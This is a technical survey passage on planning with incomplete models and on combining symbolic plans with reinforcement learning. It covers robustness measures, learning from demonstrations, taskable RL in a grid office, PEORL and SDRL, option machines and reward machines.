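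The translation adds a hidden fact for each mark, such as "*pick-up* needs a light ball". The planner doesn't know whether the fact is true, and no action can change it. Each candidate model corresponds to one possible initial state, which has the same probability as the model. The translation also removes each action's preconditions and gives the action a separate rule for every combination of its marks, so *pick-up* gets four rules.

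| Needs a light ball | Makes the ball dirty | Extra condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the ball is light | the robot holds the ball, which is dirty |
| yes | no | the ball is light | the robot holds the ball |
| no | yes | none | the robot holds the ball, which is dirty |
| no | no | none | the robot holds the ball |

All four rules also require the three certain preconditions. If no rule applies, nothing changes, under the generous convention. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a plan has robustness of at least ρ exactly when its translated version reaches the goal with probability at least ρ. One can therefore look for the most robust plan by raising ρ until the planner finds no solution. However, each further mark on an action doubles its number of rules.

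They tested the translation with a planner called Probabilistic-FF and a limit of 15 minutes per problem. In one set of problems, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks in two cities. The robots came from up to five manufacturers, and each manufacturer's robots had a 0.7 probability of being unable to lift heavy containers. This ability is fixed, so if a robot fails once, it will fail every time, and so will every other robot from the same manufacturer. The planner can improve the probability of success only by using robots from another manufacturer, and with *k* manufacturers that probability is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

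| Makes available | Highest possible robustness | Actions in the plan for ρ = 0.3 | Highest ρ solved | Actions in that plan | Planning time for it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 32 | 0.3 | 32 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 36 | 0.5 | 42 | 42.0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 40 | 0.6 | 50 | 108.2 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 44 | 0.7 | 58 | 253.1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 48 | 0.8 | 66 | 550.9 |

The planner reached the highest possible threshold in each case (tested in steps of 0.1), but its plans were longer than necessary. With five makes available and a threshold of 0.4, it used all five, although two would have given 0.51. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the translation, which ignores action costs.

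In a second set of problems, satellites had lenses that might be flawed. With five lens materials and a threshold of 0.7, the planner ran out of time, even though a plan with a robustness of 0.7075 existed. The method also performed poorly when a program placed the marks at random in four standard test domains, because there was often no alternative action to make a plan safer.

### The difficulty of computing robustness

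Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, report that computing the robustness of a plan is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P"). The better-known class NP contains problems of deciding whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and #P contains the problems of counting such solutions. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any in #P, and so at least as hard as any in NP. No known algorithm solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

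With equal weights, a plan's robustness is the number of models in which it succeeds divided by 2ᴷ, so computing it is a counting problem. A program can easily check one model by stepping through the plan, but 10 marks give 1,024 models, and 30 give more than a billion.

The proof in Nguyen's dissertation shows that a robustness calculation can count the solutions of a logic puzzle, a problem already known to be #P-complete. The puzzle has *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions of the form "*x* or *y* is true". Each variable has an action that may or may not add a certain fact, so each possible model corresponds to one assignment of values to the variables. For each condition, the plan performs the actions for *x* and *y*, then an action that needs the fact, deletes it and achieves one part of the goal. The plan succeeds in exactly those models whose assignments satisfy every condition,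 so its robustness multiplied by 2ⁿ is the number of solutions.

The result applies under both conventions and concerns evaluating a single finished plan, before any search for a better one. But it is a worst-case result. In the example with eight models, the outcome depended on only two marks, and one multiplication was enough. A planner can also work with estimates. Nguyen's planner PISA, which uses the strict convention, calculates lower and upper bounds on a plan's robustness and works out the exact value only if the upper bound is higher than the robustness of the best plan so far. Nguyen and colleagues found that PISA handled much larger problems than the translation did. In most of the domains they tested, it also produced better plans in less time than an earlier planner for incomplete models.

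### Learning from plans that worked

A library of successful plans can supplement an incomplete model without any marks, because the plans contain information about what actions require, even if nobody has written those requirements down. *Model-Lite Case-Based Planning* (Zhuo, Kambhampati and Nguyen, 2012) describes a system that uses such a library. The system first makes a rough plan from the incomplete model. Next it matches the objects in old plans to those in the new problem, cuts out the action sequences that apply, and keeps the ones that occur often. Finally it joins these sequences where they overlap, until they cover the steps of the rough plan.

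In their example, block C is on block A, and the goal is a tower with D on C, C on B and B on A. One fragment from the library builds the tower but doesn't first remove C from A. Another removes C but builds only part of the tower. The two fragments share four actions, and the system joins them at those actions into a complete plan, dropping two opening actions that don't apply.

With 60% of the predicates (the kinds of fact in the model) present, the system correctly solved 88% of test problems with blocks, and 84% and 79% in two transport domains. It generally did better than OAKPlan, a leading planner that adapts a single old plan. The comparison is somewhat unfair because OAKPlan was designed for complete models but received the incomplete one here. The new system also uses the incomplete model for its final check, so it can still return a plan that violates an unlisted precondition if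 the fragments don't happen to satisfy it. A library can also be combined with marks. Nguyen and colleagues extended PISA to use past plans, which made its new plans more robust and reduced the modelling work.

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) addresses a more serious gap, in which the model has no symbol for the relevant fact. In its example, a robot delivers objects from a 3D printer to a worker. If an object is still hot, the robot should apply a coolant first, but its model contains nothing about temperature. A human teacher demonstrates the task by applying coolant and then delivering the object, although delivery alone would be enough according to the robot's model. If the teacher never wastes a step, the extra action must serve a purpose that the model doesn't represent.

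Their algorithm adds an invented fact to the model and tries it as a precondition or effect of different actions. It searches for the smallest set of changes that makes every demonstration a valid and optimal plan. Several repaired models may meet these conditions, so it plans for all of them together, using a translation like the one for marked models.

| Predicates removed from the model | Problems solved with the unrepaired model | Problems solved after repair |
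|---|---|---|
| One | 0 of 61 | 61 of 61 |
| Two | 0 of 55 | 55 of 55 |
| Three | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

These totals combine two test domains, and the repaired models come from the version of the method that is fastest for larger gaps, which processes one demonstration at a time. The perfect score is partly by design, because Sharma and colleagues supplied enough demonstrations for every test to succeed. Each incomplete model needed only two to six demonstrations, but the search for repairs could be slow, taking about seven hours in one domain with three predicates missing.

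These tests removed only facts that were false at the start. The printer example is harder because the object is hot from the start and the robot has no sensor reading that shows this. A separate simulation did include a fact of this kind, whether an item is fragile, and the robot learned to pack fragile items on top.

The inference depends heavily on the teacher. A teacher who applies coolant out of habit, even to cold objects, would lead the algorithm to infer a requirement that doesn't exist. The algorithm also can't detect a gap in the robot's model if the demonstration is valid in that model and has the same cost as the robot's own plan.

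### Doubts that nobody had

The robustness measure covers only gaps the modeller has marked. Nguyen and colleagues state that the method treats any fact missing from an action's lists as irrelevant to that action. If the modeller never suspects a problem with the gripper, the plan for the heavy ball has a robustness of 1, whatever the gripper's actual condition. Handling unmarked gaps requires evidence from outside the model, such as demonstrations or the robot's own experience.

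McCarthy had raised a similar objection to using probabilities for the qualification problem. He argued that people usually think of the normal case first, without listing the bridges and sea monsters, so they have no list to attach probabilities to. The 2ᴷ candidate models are such a list. It works well for the gripper, where the modeller has a specific suspicion, but it leaves out complications the modeller hasn't thought of.

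The measure also assumes that the goal is complete. Suppose both marks on *pick-up* have a weight of ½ and the goal mentions only the heavy ball's location. The plan to carry the ball to the second room then has a robustness of 0.5, because it succeeds only if the gripper can lift the ball. If the user also wants the ball clean and the goal includes this, the plan's robustness drops to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the user wants it clean but doesn't say so, the planner still reports 0.5, even though the modeller has marked that picking up the ball may make it dirty.

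## A complete goal with a learned controller: coffee and mail in a grid office

In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020), the user states a goal in high-level facts, a planner finds steps that lead to it, and the robot uses reinforcement learning to learn how to carry out each step. The planning model can leave out walls and distances because the robot learns about them by moving around.

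They call the problem *taskable* reinforcement learning. Normally someone has to program a new reward function for each task, and the agent then learns a new policy from scratch. In planning, someone only has to specify a new goal.

Their running example is a robot in a grid of cells. It picks up coffee when it reaches a coffee machine and mail when it reaches the mail room, and it delivers whatever it is carrying when it enters the office cell. Users can also send it to four marked cells, A to D. The robot gets a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for trying to walk through a wall or stepping on a forbidden cell. In an earlier version of the work, *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019) label the forbidden cells as furniture.

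### From the goal to a reward

The user can choose from 14 facts, which a labelling function detects. They cover what the robot is carrying, what it has delivered, which places it has visited and whether it is at one of them now. The request to deliver coffee and mail becomes the goal {*delivered-coffee*, *delivered-mail*}. A goal can also list facts that must be false, but this one doesn't.

The system then builds the reward for the task automatically. If *r* is the reward the environment already gives for a move and *R* is a fixed bonus, the robot receives

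- *r* + *R* for a move that reaches a goal state,
- *r* for any other move before that,
- 0 once it is in a goal state, which it can no longer leave.

Whether the best policy for this reward reaches the goal depends on the move costs, the bonus *R* and the discount factor γ. Suppose every move has a cost, there is no bonus or discounting (*R* = 0 and γ = 1), and at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. Illanes and colleagues prove that the best policy then reaches the goal with probability 1, at the lowest expected cost. A policy that might never get there has an infinite expected cost, so it can't be the best.

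Discounting undermines this argument. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks back and forth forever has a return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. If the only way to the goal is to step on a piece of furniture and then make one more move, the return is −10 − 0.9 × 1 = −10.9, so the robot does better by never finishing. Rewards along the way can cause a similar problem, because the robot may get a higher return from collecting them than from reaching the goal.

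The designer can also remove the costs and give a bonus of 1 at the goal. With γ = 1, the best policy maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, even if no policy can guarantee it. If γ is below 1 and moves always work as expected, the best policy takes the shortest route.

### From the goal to a plan

The planning model has nine actions, such as *get-coffee*, *deliver-mail* and *visit-A*. The action *deliver-coffee*, for example, requires *have-coffee* to be true. It makes *have-coffee* false and makes *delivered-coffee* and *at-office* true.

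Each action also has a stopping condition, which is *have-coffee* for *get-coffee* and *at-office* for both delivery actions. Each condition defines an option, which the robot learns as a separate small task with a reward built in the same way. The two delivery actions share one option, so the robot learns the way to the office only once.

For the coffee and mail, a planner might return the sequence

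*get-coffee*, *get-mail*, *deliver-coffee*, *deliver-mail*.

The simplest controller runs the corresponding options in this order. The last option ends immediately because the robot is already in the office. But even if the robot starts next to the mail room, it still has to fetch the coffee first.

A *partial-order plan* keeps the same actions but only the necessary ordering constraints. Here the robot must get the coffee before delivering it and get the mail before delivering it. Six of the 24 possible orders satisfy both constraints. In the 2019 version, Illanes and colleagues obtained such plans by solving an optimization problem that relaxes the order of an existing sequential plan. A second learner, the *meta-controller*, then chooses among the actions that the plan currently allows. It can use the robot's exact position, which the planning model doesn't include.

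### What the model must get right

Illanes and colleagues give a condition under which this procedure is guaranteed to work. Let *L*(*s*) be the set of facts that the labelling function finds in state *s*. A planning model is *consistent* with the environment if, for every action *a* and every state *s* that meets its preconditions, the best policy for the corresponding option ends with probability 1, and every state *s*′ in which it might end satisfies

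*L*(*s*′) = (*L*(*s*) \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

The option must produce all the effects in the model and no others. This is the update rule for classical planning, applied to what the robot's learned behaviour does in the environment.

Strictly speaking, even the office model fails this test. A robot that enters the office with both items delivers both, but in the model, *deliver-coffee* delivers only the coffee. The difference is harmless here because the robot needs to deliver the mail anyway.

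Suppose the model is consistent, the environment's rewards meet the conditions above, and a plan exists from the initial state. The best policy that follows the sequential plan then reaches the goal with probability 1. So does the best policy that follows the partial-order plan, and so does the best policy that can choose any option at any time. These policies may differ in value, but always in the same order:

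unrestricted ≥ options ≥ partial-order plan ≥ sequential plan.

This is because each restriction only removes policies. Every policy that follows the sequential plan also follows the partial-order plan, every policy that follows the partial-order plan uses only options, and every policy that uses options is a policy over single moves. The best policy in a set can't be worse than the best policy in any subset of it.

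An invented layout shows how each restriction can hurt performance. The robot starts 2 moves from the mail room and 4 from coffee machine 1. Coffee machine 2 is farther from the robot but closer to the office. Each option has learned the shortest route to its own stopping condition, so *get-coffee* always leads to the nearest machine.

| What the robot may do | Best route, with moves for each part | Total moves |
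|---|---|---|
| Follow the sequential plan | machine 1 (4), mail room (4), office (10) | 18 |
| Follow the partial-order plan | mail room (2), machine 1 (4), office (10) | 16 |
| Use any option at any time | mail room (2), cell A (5), machine 2 (3), office (4) | 14 |
| Make any single move | mail room (2), machine 2 (6), office (4) | 12 |

The partial-order plan lets the robot collect the mail first. With all the options available, the robot can also visit cell A, which isn't part of the plan but is closer to machine 2, so *get-coffee* then leads to that machine. Without options, the robot can walk directly to machine 2.

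The theorems compare the best policies of each type, but not how long a learner needs to find them. The restrictions help by shortening that time.

### Learning speed in the office

Illanes and colleagues trained the robot on four office tasks of roughly increasing difficulty, with up to 5 million training steps for each. The methods with options kept what they had learned about each option from one task to the next, but the meta-controller started from scratch on each task. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and tested the current policy from 10 fixed starting states.

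| Method, last office task | Training steps | Quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order plan | 70,000 | typically 10 steps longer than optimal |
| Options without a plan | at least 1,800,000 | comparable |
| Q-learning over single moves | 3,850,000 | optimal |

Standard hierarchical learning, which uses options but no plan, needed about 26 times as many steps as the plan-based method. Both had options from the earlier tasks, so this comparison isolates the benefit of the plan fairly well. The comparison with Q-learning is less fair, because Q-learning had to learn each task from scratch.

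The quality of the policies also followed the predicted order. With more training, standard hierarchical learning found policies only 5 steps longer than optimal, although it never settled on a stable policy within the 5 million steps. Only Q-learning found an optimal policy. For a robot that has to handle many different requests, taking 10 extra steps may be acceptable if it can learn each new task so quickly.

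### Wood that turns into planks

The second test environment is a grid inspired by the game Minecraft. The agent collects raw materials and takes them to workshops to make tools and other goods. To get a gem, for example, it must first make a pickaxe, which requires wood and iron.

The planning model has a more serious gap here because it omits a side effect, similar to the gripper soiling a ball. If the agent crosses a tool bench while carrying wood, the wood automatically becomes a plank, even if the agent needs the wood for something else. An option for fetching iron can therefore undo an earlier step.

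Learning doesn't necessarily close this gap. The option for fetching iron has a reward based on the cost of reaching the iron, with no extra penalty for losing the wood. If the shortest route crosses a bench, the best policy for that option crosses it. The robot can learn from this reward how to carry out a step, but not what the step should leave unchanged. The meta-controller might learn to fetch the iron first, if the plan allows it.

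In these tasks, the partial-order method did no better than standard hierarchical learning. Following the sequential plan still gave reasonable results after very little training. The ordering theorem doesn't rule out these results, because the model is inconsistent and the theorem concerns the best possible policies, not those found in limited training.

### Checking which part of the plan still works

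Illanes and colleagues try to recover from such surprises with *execution monitoring*, which checks the facts that actually hold and chooses the next step accordingly. Their method uses *regression*, a way of working backwards from the goal. If a set of facts *C* must hold after action *a*, the facts that must hold before it are

(*C* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*),

provided that *a* doesn't make anything in *C* false. The formula removes what the action will achieve and adds what it needs. For the coffee and mail, it gives these conditions:

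| Rest of the plan | Facts that must hold first |
|---|---|
| nothing | *delivered-coffee*, *delivered-mail* |
| *deliver-mail* | *delivered-coffee*, *have-mail* |
| *deliver-coffee*, *deliver-mail* | *have-coffee*, *have-mail* |
| *get-mail*, *deliver-coffee*, *deliver-mail* | *have-coffee* |
| the whole plan | none |

*Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) describes how to use such a list. The robot finds the shortest remaining plan whose condition holds and carries out that plan's first action. If no condition holds, it makes a new plan. The basic idea goes back to PLANEX, a 1972 system.

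Suppose the robot happens to pass through the mail room on its way to the coffee machine. When it has the coffee, it also has the mail, so it skips *get-mail* and goes to the office. If someone then takes the coffee, only the condition for the whole plan holds, and the robot returns to the machine. It still has the mail, so it doesn't fetch it again.

The sequential list can be too rigid. Suppose a colleague delivers the mail while the robot is getting the coffee. The shortest plan in the table that fits starts with *get-mail*, so the robot would try to fetch mail that has already been delivered. In a different valid order, *deliver-coffee* comes last and requires only *have-coffee* and *delivered-mail*, both of which hold.

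Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, extend the method to check all the orders that a partial-order plan allows. Their method works backwards through the parts these orders share, so it doesn't have to list each order separately. On standard planning problems, it was 2 to 17 times faster than monitoring a sequential plan and up to 2.5 times more robust.

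Monitoring substantially improved the partial-order method in the Minecraft-like world, though the method still didn't find high-quality policies. If wood has become a plank, the monitor can send the agent back for more wood, but it doesn't change the option that carried the wood across the bench, so the agent may make the same mistake again. Because of this risk, the guarantee of reaching the goal survives only if the monitor never moves from a shorter remaining plan to a longer one, according to Illanes and colleagues. The order of quality no longer applies, whether or not the monitor meets this condition.

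*Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that also changes the model. A monitor tracks the low-level behaviour, and when it detects new information about the environment, the system updates its model and plans again. In principle, the system could add the missing effect of the bench if its monitor can detect that effect and its model can represent it.

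### Does the goal have to be complete?

Den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Option Machines*, criticize earlier combinations of planning and reinforcement learning, including this one, for requiring a planning model and a planning goal that specifies the task completely. In their own system, instructions are only advice, and the environment reward defines the task.

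The criticism applies to Illanes and colleagues' system. Suppose the user wants the coffee hot but asks only for coffee and mail. The sequential plan fetches the coffee first, and it may cool while the robot gets the mail. None of the 14 facts describes temperature, and the reward is the same for hot and cold coffee, so more training won't help, as with the tea leaves.

The furniture is a partial exception. It appears in neither the user's goal nor the facts in the planning model, but the robot still learns to avoid it because the environment's reward includes a penalty of 10 for stepping on it. The goal therefore has to include everything except what these penalties already cover. As in the disk example, the protection depends on the size of the penalty, and the robot will cross a piece of furniture if the way around is more than 9 moves longer.

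For Grzes and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, the criticism seems too broad. They use a plan to give a learner small extra rewards for progress. In the version that Illanes and colleagues describe, Φ(*s*) is the number of steps of the plan completed in state *s*, and each move earns an additional

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Shaping rewards of this form don't change which policy is best, so the original reward still defines the task. An incomplete planning goal may therefore slow learning, but it doesn't make an unwanted outcome the best one. Illanes and colleagues tried adding such rewards to Q-learning and to standard hierarchical learning. They saw no noticeable effect in the office and only a limited effect in the Minecraft-like world.

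### PEORL: a required goal and an unknown reward

Den Hengst and colleagues also criticize PEORL (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018), a system designed to let learning improve the plan. Its planner receives a goal with two parts: a state that the plan must reach, and a minimum value for the plan's *quality*, which is the sum of the learned reward estimates for the plan's steps. The system must learn these estimates by acting, because the planning problem doesn't include the environment's reward function.

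PEORL starts with any plan that reaches the goal state. It carries out the plan's options, updates the estimates, and then runs the planner again to find a plan of higher quality than the last one. Steps it hasn't tried have a very high default value, which makes the planner more likely to try them. The process ends when the planner can't find a better plan.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. In one version, the taxi received a reward of 30 if it visited a particular square before arriving at the destination, although the goal didn't require the visit. An ordinary planner took the shortest route every time and never found the reward, and neither did Q-learning or a hierarchical learner with hand-written options. PEORL found it while trying longer plans and changed its route.

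In another test, an agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid and open a door. The grid contained bumpers with penalties of 15 or 30, which the planning model left out. PEORL learned to avoid them as far as possible, while the ordinary planner kept following its shortest plans.

A PEORL goal can therefore omit something the user cares about, as long as the reward includes it and the planning model can distinguish the relevant plans. For the taxi, Yang and colleagues added a fact recording whether it had visited the special square. But PEORL can't abandon the stated goal state, however much it learns about the reward. The charge is only partly right here, because the stated goal must be correct but needn't be complete.

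### SDRL: a model without a stated goal

Not all of these systems need a complete planning goal. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) keeps a planning model but removes the required goal state, and its planner looks only for a plan of higher quality than the previous one. Illanes and colleagues likewise describe SDRL as receiving a model without a particular goal and having to generate goals that help it maximize an unknown reward.

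A second taxi experiment shows the difference this makes. The taxi could collect a coupon worth 10 and deliver a passenger for a reward of 50. The experiment ran through a series of 10 tasks, and the reward for the passenger fell by 5 after every 2,000 episodes. Through Task 7, the best policy was to collect the coupon and then deliver the passenger. From Task 8, when the delivery was worth 15, the best policy was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger.

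SDRL switched, but PEORL continued to deliver the passenger because its goal required it. SDRL had learned more slowly than PEORL at the start of the first task because it had to discover that delivering passengers was worthwhile.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that a fixed goal can restrict exploration unnecessarily. This is right if the reward matches what the user wants. But if the user wants the passenger delivered and the falling reward is a mistake, PEORL still delivers the passenger, while SDRL stops delivering. A stated goal and a reward can therefore each make up for flaws in the other.

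SDRL also works on problems where the agent sees only pixels. In the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must fetch a key, which earns 100 points, and then open a door for another 300. This takes more than 200 actions, and a standard deep Q-learning system often scores zero. Lyu and colleagues described the room with six locations, which gave 13 possible subtasks. SDRL found the key after about 500,000 samples and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. A hierarchical learner without a planner still did not reliably reach 400 after about 2.5 million.

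SDRL's planner can also learn that a step in its model doesn't work in practice. If the agent succeeds in fewer than 90 of its last 100 attempts at a subtask, SDRL gives the subtask a large penalty, and the planner tends to avoid it. Three of the 13 subtasks were too difficult for the agent to learn, and the planner dropped them. SDRL therefore depends less on an accurate model than does a system that assumes every option will have its planned effect.

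Den Hengst and colleagues also criticize these systems for needing a planning model, and that criticism does apply to SDRL. Lyu and colleagues argue that the model can be coarse and somewhat inaccurate, but a person still has to write it. SDRL also needs a labelling function to recognize its facts on the screen, for example by checking whether the player's outline overlaps the key.

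## Instructions as advice: option machines in the maze and craft worlds

An *option machine* is a reinforcement learning agent that receives a high-level instruction, much like a recipe, to help it learn faster. The environment's reward, not the instruction, defines its task. Den Hengst and colleagues criticized earlier systems for needing a complete planning goal, and designed option machines for incomplete instructions. An agent may follow such an instruction perfectly and still earn little reward.

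They give three reasons why complete instructions are hard to get. Someone who knows how to do a task well may be unable to explain how. A task may have so many possible solutions that only partial advice is practical, such as how to open and close a game of chess. The best solution may also depend on facts the writer doesn't have, such as what the agent can do or what the user likes. Driving directions and clinical guidelines are common examples of incomplete instructions.

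Their instructions are underspecified in two senses. First, they name steps, such as "bake", without giving the individual movements. The plans for delivering coffee and mail had the same kind of gap, which the robot filled by learning. Second, following the instructions doesn't guarantee a high reward. Den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues (2022) define this more exactly in a short version of the paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Option Machines (EA)*. Every course of action that satisfies a fully specified instruction earns a high return, but only some of those that satisfy an underspecified instruction do. Similarly, a planning goal was incomplete if some outcomes that satisfied it were unacceptable to the user.

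### A pie recipe as a machine

Their running example is a recipe: mix the ingredients until smooth, fill the pie plate, bake at 180°C until golden, and finish with either a home-made topping or one from the pantry. They represent it as a *finite-state transducer*, a simple machine with a fixed set of internal states. At each step the machine reads an input, moves to another state or stays where it is, and produces an output. Here the input is the set of events that a labelling function detects, such as *smooth*, and the output is the set of options the agent may use next. In symbols,

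δ(*q*, *L*(*s*)) = (*q*′, *O*),

where *q* is the machine's current state, *L*(*s*) is the set of events in environment state *s*, *q*′ is the machine's next state and *O* is the set of permitted options.

| Machine state | Permitted options | Event that ends this state |
|---|---|---|
| *q*₀ | *mix* | *smooth* |
| *q*₁ | *fill* | *pie-plate-filled* |
| *q*₂ | *bake* | *golden* |
| *q*₃ | *make-topping*, *pantry-topping* | *topping-applied* |
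| *q*₄ | none | none |

When the labelling function detects *smooth*, the machine moves to *q*₁ and immediately permits *fill*. If a machine specifies no option at some point, the agent uses a separate fallback option.

The user doesn't have to design the machine by hand. Existing software can convert a formula in linear temporal logic into a transducer. One way to write the recipe uses the "until" operator U, which also appeared in the formula for keeping a robot off the kitchen counter:

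*mix* U (*smooth* ∧ (*fill* U (*pie-plate-filled* ∧ (*bake* U (*golden* ∧ ((*make-topping* ∨ *pantry-topping*) U *topping-applied*)))))).

The formula is awkward to read but simple in structure. Each option continues until an event occurs, and the next begins at that moment.

The machine's events and options leave out one detail of the recipe, the temperature of 180°C, so the policy for *bake* has to find a suitable temperature by trial and error. It can do so if the reward depends on how the pie turns out. Den Hengst and colleagues point out that even the full recipe may not guarantee a tasty pie, because baking takes more knowledge than the recipe contains.

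### From an event to an action

The agent repeats the same cycle at every time step:

1. The labelling function detects the events in the current environment state.
2. The transducer reads these events, moves to its next state and outputs the permitted options.
3. The agent selects one of the permitted options.
4. That option's policy chooses a single low-level action.
5. The environment returns a reward and a new state.

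In the original options framework, from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), each option has its own starting and stopping conditions. In an option machine, the transducer controls when each option starts and stops, and this can depend on everything that has happened so far. The same *mix* policy can therefore be used for both the dough and the filling of one cake, or for several recipes.

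Den Hengst and colleagues compare three rules for the third step. The *fixed* rule ranks all options in advance, and the agent uses the highest-ranked one the machine permits. The *greedy* rule selects the option with the highest estimated return in the current state. The *sticky* rule keeps the previous option while the machine permits it, and otherwise works like the greedy rule.

Suppose the agent estimates a return of 0.50 for making a topping and 0.49 for using one from the pantry. It starts making the topping, and one step later the estimate for that option drops to 0.48. A greedy agent now heads for the pantry, and it may turn back when the estimates next change. A sticky agent keeps making the topping. The fixed rule is the most stable, but an agent that ranks the pantry first can't switch options if the pantry is empty. The recipe permits both options because its writer may not know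 whether the pantry is empty or whether the agent is physically able to make a topping.

### Which option gets the credit

Each option has an *actor*, which is its policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the return from each state. After a batch of episodes, the learner works backwards through each episode and calculates

*g* = *g*ₑ + *g*ₛ

for every step. Here *g*ₑ is the discounted environment reward from that step to the end of the episode, and *g*ₛ is a discounted shaping reward. If *g* is higher than the critic's estimate, the learner makes the action it took more likely, and if *g* is lower, less likely. It also moves the critic's estimate towards *g*.

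The shaping reward is a fixed bonus ρ for each change of machine state. If the mixture becomes smooth on the third step from now, *g*ₛ is ρ × γ². The calculation restarts at each change, so mixing earns no bonus for filling the plate later. But the environment reward extends to the end of the episode, so the mixing policy also gets credit or blame for the finished pie.

In each of the first three states of the recipe, only one option can be active, so that option's policy must have caused the change to the next state. In *q*₃, two options may alternate. If the agent works on a home-made topping for five steps, abandons it, and applies one from the pantry in three more, the learner uses all eight steps to update *pantry-topping*, because it was the last option active in that state. This prevents *make-topping* from getting credit for a topping it didn't produce, but it also trains *pantry-topping*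 on five steps of unrelated work.

### Earlier programs with gaps

The idea of using learning to complete a partial program goes back to the 1990s. Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* describes programs that leave some decisions open as *choice states*. The learner makes these choices but must follow the rest of the program. A simple example is "repeatedly choose right or down", which rules out every policy that goes up or left.

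The test problem was a world of hallways and obstacles with about 3,600 states, where the agent received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal. The program divided the journey into hallways and offered four strategies for getting past an obstacle, two that backed away from it and two that followed the wall. The learner chose the direction and the strategy. With this program, Q-learning needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that took ordinary Q-learning 9 million.

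As in an option machine, the environment supplies the reward, so the program doesn't define the task. Parr and Russell prove that their learner converges to the best policy the program allows. If the program excludes every good policy, the learner can't find one, whatever the reward. An option machine is less restrictive. It limits which named option is active, but that option's policy can learn to take any low-level action.

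In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell gave partial programs a fuller language with subroutines, interrupts and memory. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, treats these programs as forerunners of newer systems, some of which use large pretrained models to write the high-level program.

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) gives the learner much less. A *policy sketch* is only a list of subtask names. The sketch for making a plank is *get wood*, *use toolshed*, and the one for making a stick is *get wood*, *use workbench*. The learner receives no definition of *get wood* and no signal when it has finished that step. But both tasks use the same policy for *get wood*, and both reward only the finished product, so the policy gradually learns to do what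 the name suggests. It also has to learn when to stop and let the next policy take over.

With sketches, as with option machines, the environment reward defines the task. Given this earlier work, Den Hengst and colleagues' claim that theirs is the first approach to speed up learning with high-level, underspecified instructions seems too strong. Their clearer advance is that their instructions can include loops, alternatives and steps in a flexible order, whereas a sketch is a single fixed sequence.

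*Reward machines* use the instruction to define the reward instead of treating it as advice. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) also uses a finite-state machine that reads detected events, but this machine outputs the reward. For a robot that must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations, the machine stays in its first state until the robot has coffee. It then moves to a second state, in which reaching the office earns a reward of 1. If the robot steps on a decoration in either state, the machine moves to a state with no further rewards.

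Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that because someone has to program the reward function, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. Their learner uses this structure to learn more from each move. If the robot enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the learner can calculate what the same move would have earned in the second machine state. The robot therefore starts learning the way to the office before it has found the coffee. In problems small enough for a table of values, the method converges to an optimal policy for the reward machine.

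That guarantee covers only what the writer put in the machine. If the writer forgets the decorations, the reward omits them too, and the robot has no reason to avoid them. Reward machines therefore suit a user who can say exactly what counts as success. Option machines suit cases where a reward already exists and the person giving advice doesn't know everything it depends on.

With a reward machine, the agent learns a separate policy or set of value estimates for each machine state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of a temporal-logic formula. With an option machine, the agent has one policy for each named option and reuses it in every state that calls for that option.

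### Doors that look the same

Den Hengst and colleagues tested option machines in two worlds from Andreas and colleagues. One is the craft world, a Minecraft-like grid similar to the one Illanes and colleagues used. The instructions in the craft world fully specify the task. The other is a maze of rooms connected by doors, some of which need a key. Each maze task has a goal room, and in the original version the instruction is a list of directions to that room.

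The maze instructions are underspecified because the event detector detects whether the agent is in a doorway, but not whether the door leads to the right room. If the instruction has two steps, the machine reaches its final state after the agent passes through any two doors.

In the *single-task* tests, the agent learned each task separately. No method solved the maze, where the agent has to find the goal room by chance before it gets any reward. The instruction doesn't help the agent explore, because the options start with random policies and the option machine can't detect whether the agent chose the right door. In the craft world, fixed option machines and reward machines did about equally well and significantly better than the other methods.

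In the *multi-task* tests, training began with tasks that needed only two options and moved on to longer tasks once the mean reward reached 0.8. Option machines now learned faster than every other method in both worlds. Short maze tasks give the agent a reasonable chance of reaching the goal room, and longer tasks can then reuse the policies learned on the short ones. Den Hengst and colleagues used no shaping reward in the maze, so they attribute the whole advantage there to named options.

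Reward machines failed in the multi-task maze because they rely on the instruction to specify the full task. A reward machine built from events that only record doorways gives the same reward for a wrong route as for the right one, so an agent could become optimal for that machine without ever reaching the goal room. This is little evidence against reward machines where their assumption holds, since their inventors meant the machine to be the reward function. The failure shows what can happen when a user mistakes a partial description of the reward function for the function itself.

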